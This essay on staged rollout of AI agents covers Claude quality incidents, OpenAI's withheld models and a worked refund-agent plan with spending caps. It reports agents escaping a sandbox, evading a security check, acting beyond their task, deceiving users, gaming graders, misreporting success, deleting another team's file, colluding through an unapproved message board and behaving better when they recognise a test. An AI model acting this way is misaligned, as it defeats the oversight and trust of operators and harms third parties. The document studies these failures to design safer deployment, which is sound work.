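In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) traces the faults to the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes picked lower-quality responses than it should have.

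Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) estimates that the fault affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.

For more than three weeks before that, the affected requests were an accidental canary that nobody compared with the rest. Suppose 10% of Claude's ordinary answers are poor, and 30% of the affected ones. The overall share of poor answers is then

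0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% ≈ 10.2%.

Nobody would spot that on a chart of all answers. At 16% of requests, the overall share rises to 13.2%, which is easier to see but still doesn't show the cause. Anthropic would have had to chart each group of servers separately to catch the fault early.

The bugs also overlapped. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) quotes a notice that one fault affected Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, and another affected both Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. Anthropic had already reported a separate fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, so two people could have quite different experiences of the same model on the same day.

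Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September. An operator who builds an agent on a rented model would not see any of this in the agent's own version history. The agent's answers could get worse between July and August even if its prompt, tools, rules and model name all stayed the same.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Something similar happened the following spring to Claude Code. This time the causes were changes to the product itself, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* sets out in its postmortem of April 2026:

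| Change | Live in 2026 | Duration | Why Anthropic missed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Tests showed only a slight loss of quality |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | The usual tests found no decline |

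Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. Enough users complained about the quality that Anthropic reversed the decision.

The idle-session change was meant to make resuming work after a break faster and cheaper. It should have cleared the agent's earlier reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Anthropic's staff also missed it, partly because two unrelated changes hid it. One was an internal experiment, and the other altered how the program displayed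 the model's reasoning. This illustrates why Google advises against overlapping canaries.

A canary could also miss such a bug if the team compared all sessions together. Suppose one session in ten sits idle for over an hour. The average difference between the versions across all sessions is then a tenth of the difference among idle ones. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the team would need about a hundred times as many sessions as it would use in a comparison of idle sessions alone. To collect enough idle sessions for that narrower comparison, it would need only ten times as many sessions in all.

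Anthropic tested the instruction about short replies internally for several weeks before shipping it with a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means that the agent solves 67% of tasks instead of 70%, detecting it takes roughly 3,800 tasks for each version, by the same formula as for a canary, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Shipping the prompt with a new model also made it harder for users to identify the cause of the harm, because anyone who moved to Opus 4.7 that day got both at once.

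Users noticed the decline well before Anthropic explained it. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but says it had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

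Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It has also promised soak periods (another term for bake time) and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable. These remedies fit the faults fairly well, but a soak period helps only if someone can tell a real decline from ordinary complaints, which was difficult in March.

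The company also denied being less than open with users, telling Fortune (2026) that its postmortem documented the causes in full. LeadDev quotes a reasonable standard that such reports should cover what changed, when, who was affected, and how the company will prevent a repeat. The postmortem does that, but the company published it seven weeks after the first change.

### A persistent agent inside OpenAI

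Giving an agent more freedom can cause trouble even when few people have access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited number of its own staff and monitored what it did.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, while the public contest it was working on asked for entries on a public site. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour getting around its sandbox before publishing its work. In another case, it deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it.

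OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The publication seems to have done no harm and arguably helped the contest. If the model had posted confidential code instead, closing the entry would not have undone the disclosure either. Restricting the model to staff limited who could use it, but the sandbox that was supposed to limit what the model could do failed.

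OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It had found that models fail to retain their instructions during long tasks, so it also trained the model to retain them better. A new monitor follows the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

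OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI doesn't say how many, and it rated the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the agent could stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating seems generous, because it was largely luck that the command didn't run.

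OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks. Without the number of tasks, we can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of serious evasions. Still, the staging helped, because OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed and could withdraw the model from everyone who had it.

Companies don't control every such expansion, because users also give agents more freedom. Many experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it act without asking for approval. That choice doesn't involve a new release, so it triggers no canary or bake time. To stage this kind of expansion, a company has to treat the setting itself as a release, for instance by offering it to a few users first and comparing how often they have to undo the agent's work.

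### Stopping before release

The most dangerous abilities may be unsafe to release even to a small first group of users. As of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, set two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

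The Critical threshold became a practical concern in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet it for cybersecurity, as well as an incident involving Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. With that much overhead, a company will be tempted to monitor less as usage grows.

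In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Such persistence makes an agent useful, but it had also caused the trouble with the internal model.

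The decision is consistent with what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they rarely blocked a launch, but in 2026 deception was one of the reasons it stopped one. This is a single case, however, and as with the evidence on approval boards, nobody can observe the harm that a blocked release would have done.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* laid out controls for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox. When staff start using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After an outside release, OpenAI shifts its focus to large-scale misuse and misalignment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model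 has reached the internet. The report also says that, for research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

A 35-second limit is useful, but it is measured only from when someone or something gives the order. If the hypothetical shop's faulty agent pays out £50 every second, it pays out £1,750 in 35 seconds. If nobody notices the fault for an hour, it pays out £180,000 before the order is given. In that case most of the loss comes from slow detection, so a hard spending cap would help more than a faster switch.

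### Approved customers first

Cybersecurity models present a different problem because finding weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model in November 2026 that finds exploitable weaknesses and develops fixes. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope its users set and first released it to a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, explains that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI plans to expand access to trusted defenders.

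Governments can also ask for this kind of staged release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

A release limited to approved customers looks like a canary release but provides different evidence. Canary users should resemble everyone else, whereas a company chooses approved customers because they don't resemble attackers. If a thousand vetted defenders use the model for three months without misusing it, the company learns almost nothing about what a criminal would do with it. The trial can reveal accidents, such as a model probing systems outside its permitted scope. To assess misuse, the company needs other evidence, such as results from specialists it pays to break the safeguards.

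Restricted access can also give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model. Those fixes make the model less dangerous to release, and because the company can count them, they are a better reason to expand access than a quarter without reported problems. The benefit goes mostly to organisations that already have access, though. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the help as much as a large bank, but is less likely to get approval.

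The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists staged access among the safety measures a company can choose. A company might begin with vetted users, expand access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the model's weights at first. The company decides how many stages to use and how long each lasts. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and OpenAI commits to reassessing its reports on models at least every six months. That interval is long for a product that changes constantly. Claude Code went through all three of its harmful changes in under seven weeks, although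 the harm was far below the scale of those risks.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

The companies could make all these pauses and rollbacks because they ran the models on servers they controlled. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The company can't redirect traffic or correct the prompt on those machines. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

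Taking down the original download achieves little. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99.9% of them delete it, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can put the model back online. The company can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous version have no reason to switch.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that generates text, in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared uses such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November. OpenAI could have stopped at any point, but it couldn't withdraw a version it had already published. The staged release allowed time to look for misuse of the weaker models before people got the stronger ones.

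A company that intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers, while it can still switch the model off. This will catch many ordinary faults, but it won't show what people can do once they have removed the safeguards, so the company has to test that itself before publication.

Published weights can help with some of the failures above. A business that keeps its own copy of a model can run the same version for years on servers it controls, without anyone else changing it. If the business installs an update that turns out badly, it can return to the previous version itself. When an update made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, users had to wait for OpenAI to reverse it.

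## Which assumptions fail when an agent's permissions grow?

If a new version of an ordinary program does well with 5% of users, its operator gives it to 25% and then to everyone. The same reasoning for the hypothetical shop would be that its complaints agent did well with a £50 refund limit, so the shop can raise the limit to £2,000. That reasoning needs six premises:

1. The version stays the same while the shop tests and expands it.
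2. The harm it can do grows with the number of people who use it.
3. Good conduct at one stage predicts good conduct at the next.
4. Failures are independent of each other.
5. A small sample is enough to forecast rare harms.
6. The agent, and the people who deal with it, behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

All six assumptions hold well enough for a product carousel, but none fully holds for an agent whose permissions are growing. Some are much easier to repair than others.

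### Keeping the version fixed

An agent's memory, tools and rented model can all change during a rollout. A simpler mistake is to test one version and release another. On Foundry, customers get the latest version of an agent by default, so if the shop creates version 13 to test it, customers may be using it before the test starts. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a guide from October 2026, tells teams to pin the version that serves customers before they create a candidate. They should also record the candidate's exact version number, because promoting "latest" after testing version 13 could release a version 14 that a colleague created in the meantime.

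Pinning gets harder when an agent proposes changes to itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for this case. Each change goes through four states. It starts as a frozen candidate that nobody may alter. It becomes "audit-passed" if it does well on fresh tasks and stays within fixed rules, such as limits on tools and data. It then runs as a canary, and the operator commits it only if it meets criteria set in advance. The agent may not change itself during the canary, because the operator would then be watching a version that was never audited.

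Lonkar compares the candidate with both the current version and a fixed reference version. The candidate must beat the current version on at least one main goal and must not fall too far below the reference on any protected ability. The fixed reference prevents a slow decline. Without it, if each update could be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lose 20 points. If the operator replaces the reference, the permitted losses add up. With a 2-point margin and three replacements that may each lose 1 point, the agent can end up at most 5 points below the original.

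The rules require a lot of testing. A new version may change which mistakes its grader makes, so Lonkar recalibrates the grader for every candidate. Suppose the shop has one main goal and one protected ability, with 5,000 test tasks and 5,000 calibration tasks for each, and accepts a 5% chance of ever approving a bad change. By Lonkar's formulas, even with a perfectly fair grader, the first candidate must score about 13 points above the required improvement, and the tenth about 18 points. An agent that already handles 98% of complaints well can't improve by 13 points. Cutting the 13 points to 1 would take roughly 880,000 tasks of each kind. The formulas assume almost nothing about the scores except their range, so a method designed for rare failures should need far fewer tasks.

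In a simulation with a very generous grader, a rule without recalibration accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates, while Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful changes. But with 5,000 tasks of each kind, Lonkar's rule rejected between 24% and 47% of the useful changes, depending on the grader's bias. Lonkar has not tried the rules on a real agent.

Holding back a new version can also do harm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* simulated the upkeep of prediction models on 13 streams of shifting data. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and rollback with it, gave better results on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the old model made outdated predictions while its replacement was held back. The study gave every error the same weight, so the result may not apply to an agent that can make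 a few very serious mistakes. It suggests keeping canaries short for changes that don't affect the agent's permissions.

The shop can pin its model, prompt, tools and rules. Memory is harder to pin, because an agent that saves nothing during its canary differs from the one customers will meet a month later. The shop could start the canary with a copy of memory built up over a month, which would at least test the agent in a realistic state.

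### One percent of customers can be a large release

A small canary with a high refund limit can put as much money at risk as a full release with a low one. If the agent handles 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily complaints and may refund up to £2,000 for each, it can pay out 100 × £2,000 = £200,000 a day. A full release with a £20 limit per complaint allows the same total.

The small release is also harder to monitor. Suppose the agent wrongly pays the maximum on one complaint in a thousand. The full release then makes about ten wrong refunds a day, costing £200 in total, while the 1% release makes about one every ten days, costing £2,000. Both lose about £200 a day on average, but the 1% release has about a 50% chance of going a week without a mistake (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50), and the shop might take that as a reason to expand it.

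When the risk is financial, the fix is easy. The shop can calculate a permitted loss for each stage and gradually raise that limit instead of the number of users. Lonkar's canary limits traffic and users, but also the kinds of tool, the number of tool calls, the data, the running time and the budget. An agent that only reads and summarises may need only a traffic limit. For an agent that can change records, Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be better than a live canary.

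Other permissions are harder to quantify, partly because they combine. An agent could leak customers' records by email only if it can both read the records and send email. If the shop adds a sixth tool to the agent's five, it has five new pairs of tools to consider, and reviewing the sixth tool by itself would miss all of them.

### From reading to writing

Suppose an agent has looked up 5,000 orders without a mistake but has never issued a refund. Its sample size for refunds is zero, so the rule of three sets no upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds.

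An agent's record with fewer permissions is still useful. An agent that misreads orders will misjudge refunds, so a bad record is a good reason not to expand its permissions. A record of reading orders correctly rules out only that one cause of bad refunds.

A read-only trial would miss some of the ways coding agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, which an agent without merge access could not have done. METR, which evaluates AI models, has catalogued 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*). In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. The catalogue doesn't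 give a rate, but it's useful for deciding what to test before giving an agent the permissions involved.

An operator who judges upgrade methods only by completed tasks can choose the more dangerous one. In simulated robot experiments, Qin and colleagues compared immediate upgrades with staged ones over six rounds. The faults they planted included a new version that needed broader permissions than the existing rules allowed. With immediate upgrades, the robots completed 72.9% of their tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% by the last round. With staged checks, they completed 67.4% and there were no unsafe activations.

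Replacing an agent's model makes its past record even less reliable. The security firm Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

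Cheating rates also vary a lot between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The estimates are rough (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small gaps may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

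Gray Swan chose scenarios in which agents could cheat. A refund desk may offer fewer chances to cheat, so the differences in ordinary work could be much smaller. The shop can't know that in advance, so it should keep a separate record for each combination of model and permission, and start a new one when either changes.

### Copies that fail together

Twenty copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas twenty members of staff will make different ones. Even different models fail together more than one might expect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models a test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had independently got 60% of its answers wrong, the chance of all 37 failing on a given question would have been about six in a billion. Some of the 160 questions may be very hard or have errors in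 the answer key, but on one of them all 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 did.

Better models don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

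This matters for the shop if it uses a second model to check the first. Suppose the agent mishandles 100 complaints a day. A checker that misses 10% of them lets 10 through. If the checker has many of the same blind spots and misses 60%, it lets 60 through. To choose a checker, the shop could borrow a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026):

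correlated failure = cases where both are wrong in the same way / cases where at least one is wrong

If at least one of the two models is wrong on 50 test complaints, and both make the same mistake on 20 of those, the figure is 40%. The shop should prefer a checker with a lower figure, as long as it is accurate enough.

Shared causes also reduce the evidence a canary provides. The shop took ten days to collect its 5,000 clean complaints. If the dangerous fault appears only on certain days, such as when every copy reads a wrong price list from a supplier, the shop has ten trials, not 5,000. Ten clean days are compatible with a fault that occurs on 26% of days, which would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in that time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

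Copies can also cooperate, so limiting what each agent may do doesn't limit what they can do together. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe how OpenAI's internal agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Faisal puts the number at roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their test.

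A different model is still a better checker than another copy of the same one, but an attack that works on the agent may also work on the checker. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) estimates that 15% to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. The shop therefore needs a cap on the total that all its agents can pay out, and at least one check without a language model, such as a comparison with the payment company's records.

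### Forecasting harms that haven't happened yet

The shop's 5,000 clean complaints can't rule out a harm that occurs once in 2,000. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed using near misses to forecast such rare harms. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful response, even if it usually didn't, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

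The shop could try the same with payments to the wrong person. It would rerun each test complaint many times and find the one that most often leads to a wrong payment. Suppose the worst of 100 complaints goes wrong once in 100,000 runs, the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million complaints, which is about 100 days' work, will go wrong one time in ten. The shop would learn this without sending any real customer's money to the wrong person, but it would have to pay for many reruns.

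A forecast like this also assumes that later complaints will resemble the tested ones and that somebody will recognise the harm when it occurs. Audits of cheating in cybersecurity tests show how much the second assumption can matter. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, and that another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then individually audited 1,518 runs by 22 models. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The three audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, so part of the gap may not come from missed cheating, but a forecast extrapolated from 0.3% would still have been far too low.

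Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviours and a threat of failure, cut the cheating rate across all runs from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts, and cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A forecast made under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

Reports from users cover rarer events, but they can't give a rate without the total number of sessions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Those 121 would be about one session in 8,000 if the reports were drawn from a million sessions, but one in eight million if they were drawn from a billion. The collection is more useful as a source of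 test cases than for estimating rates. For example, 622 of the reports include destructive actions.

Forecasting seems worthwhile for mistakes that are moderately rare and that the shop could tolerate. For harms it could never accept, such as losing all its customer records, the shop should withhold the permission regardless of the forecast.

### Agents and attackers that respond to the test

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. So an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of how it passed a test.

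A harder problem is that a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test tasks and behaves perfectly on those, but misbehaves on 5% of the rest. Its measured rate is

0.20 × 5% = 1%,

and in real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate is 5%.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. The institute later replayed a scenario of this kind and reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may have behaved better because they thought they were being tested. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was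 low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Canaries have an advantage here because the tasks are real. If the canary also looks like ordinary service, the agent may see no sign that it is being tested. A prompt that mentions a trial would be a clue, and so would closer monitoring during the canary than after the release. The shop should therefore leave the trial out of the prompt and keep the same monitoring after the release.

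People also respond to a release, but a small canary attracts few attackers, so public contests give a better idea of what happens once attackers take an interest. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and found weaknesses in every model. In another set of results, Gray Swan counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. 2.8% of the attempts worked, and only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded.

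Suppose a quarter of the people who attack the shop's agent could succeed. A canary that includes two attackers has a 56% chance of showing no successful attack. If the full release attracts 20 attackers, that chance is 0.3%.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 95% chance in a thousand. The shop can therefore greatly reduce this risk by limiting how often one customer may ask and by sending repeat requests to staff. Attackers who open new accounts would get around the limit unless the shop ties it to paid orders.

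### Raising reach and permissions separately

The shop can still use progressive delivery if it raises reach and permissions one at a time. When it adds a permission, it starts again with a small share of complaints and leaves the others at the previous level. One possible plan is:

| Step | New permission | Share of complaints | Possible daily payout without a cap | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
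| 1 | Draft replies for staff to send | 5% | £0 | £0 |
| 2 | Same | 50% | £0 | £0 |
| 3 | Refund up to £20 | 1% | £2,000 | £500 |
| 4 | Same | 10% | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| 5 | Refund up to £200 | 1% | £20,000 | £800 |
| 6 | Same | 10% | £200,000 | £8,000 |
| 7 | Same | 100% | £2 million | £80,000 |

The fourth column assumes one refund per complaint. The tool gateway enforces the caps as running totals across all copies of the agent, so repeated refunds and cooperating copies can't exceed them. Each cap is somewhat above what the shop expects to pay on a normal day. If the agent reaches a cap, staff handle the rest.

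Before step 1, the shop runs the agent in shadow mode on all complaints. Before steps 3 and 5, the shop pays people to attack a sandboxed copy that has the higher refund limit, and someone outside the agent's team approves the new permission. The agent never gets permission to delete shared records or change its own limits.

The shop should count refunds, not complaints, when it decides whether to move on. At step 5, a fifth of the 100 daily complaints lead to a refund, so the agent pays about 20 refunds a day. After 15 days it has paid 300, and if all were correct, the rate of wrong refunds is probably below 1%. The shop then waits for late complaints before it goes to step 6.

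Refunds above £200 stay with staff because a small trial would take too long. If ten complaints a day call for such a refund, a 1% trial will include one every ten days and take more than eight years to reach 300 cases. The agent can draft these refunds for a person to approve.

The plan's weak point is its length. Seven steps of 15 days take three and a half months, and Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A shop that started over with each of them would never finish. It can skip most new models and treat small changes differently from large ones. Lonkar suggests setting risk tiers before anyone sees the results. A change of wording might need only a short canary at the current step. A new model would start in shadow mode and then move to step 3, while the old version keeps running with its existing permissions. The gateway, the caps and the restricted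 credentials stay in place throughout because they don't depend on the model.

The shop can also lower one setting without the other. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong person at step 6, the gateway can cut the refund limit to zero within seconds while the agent keeps drafting replies for staff. Customers might wait a little longer for refunds, but the shop would have time to find the cause.
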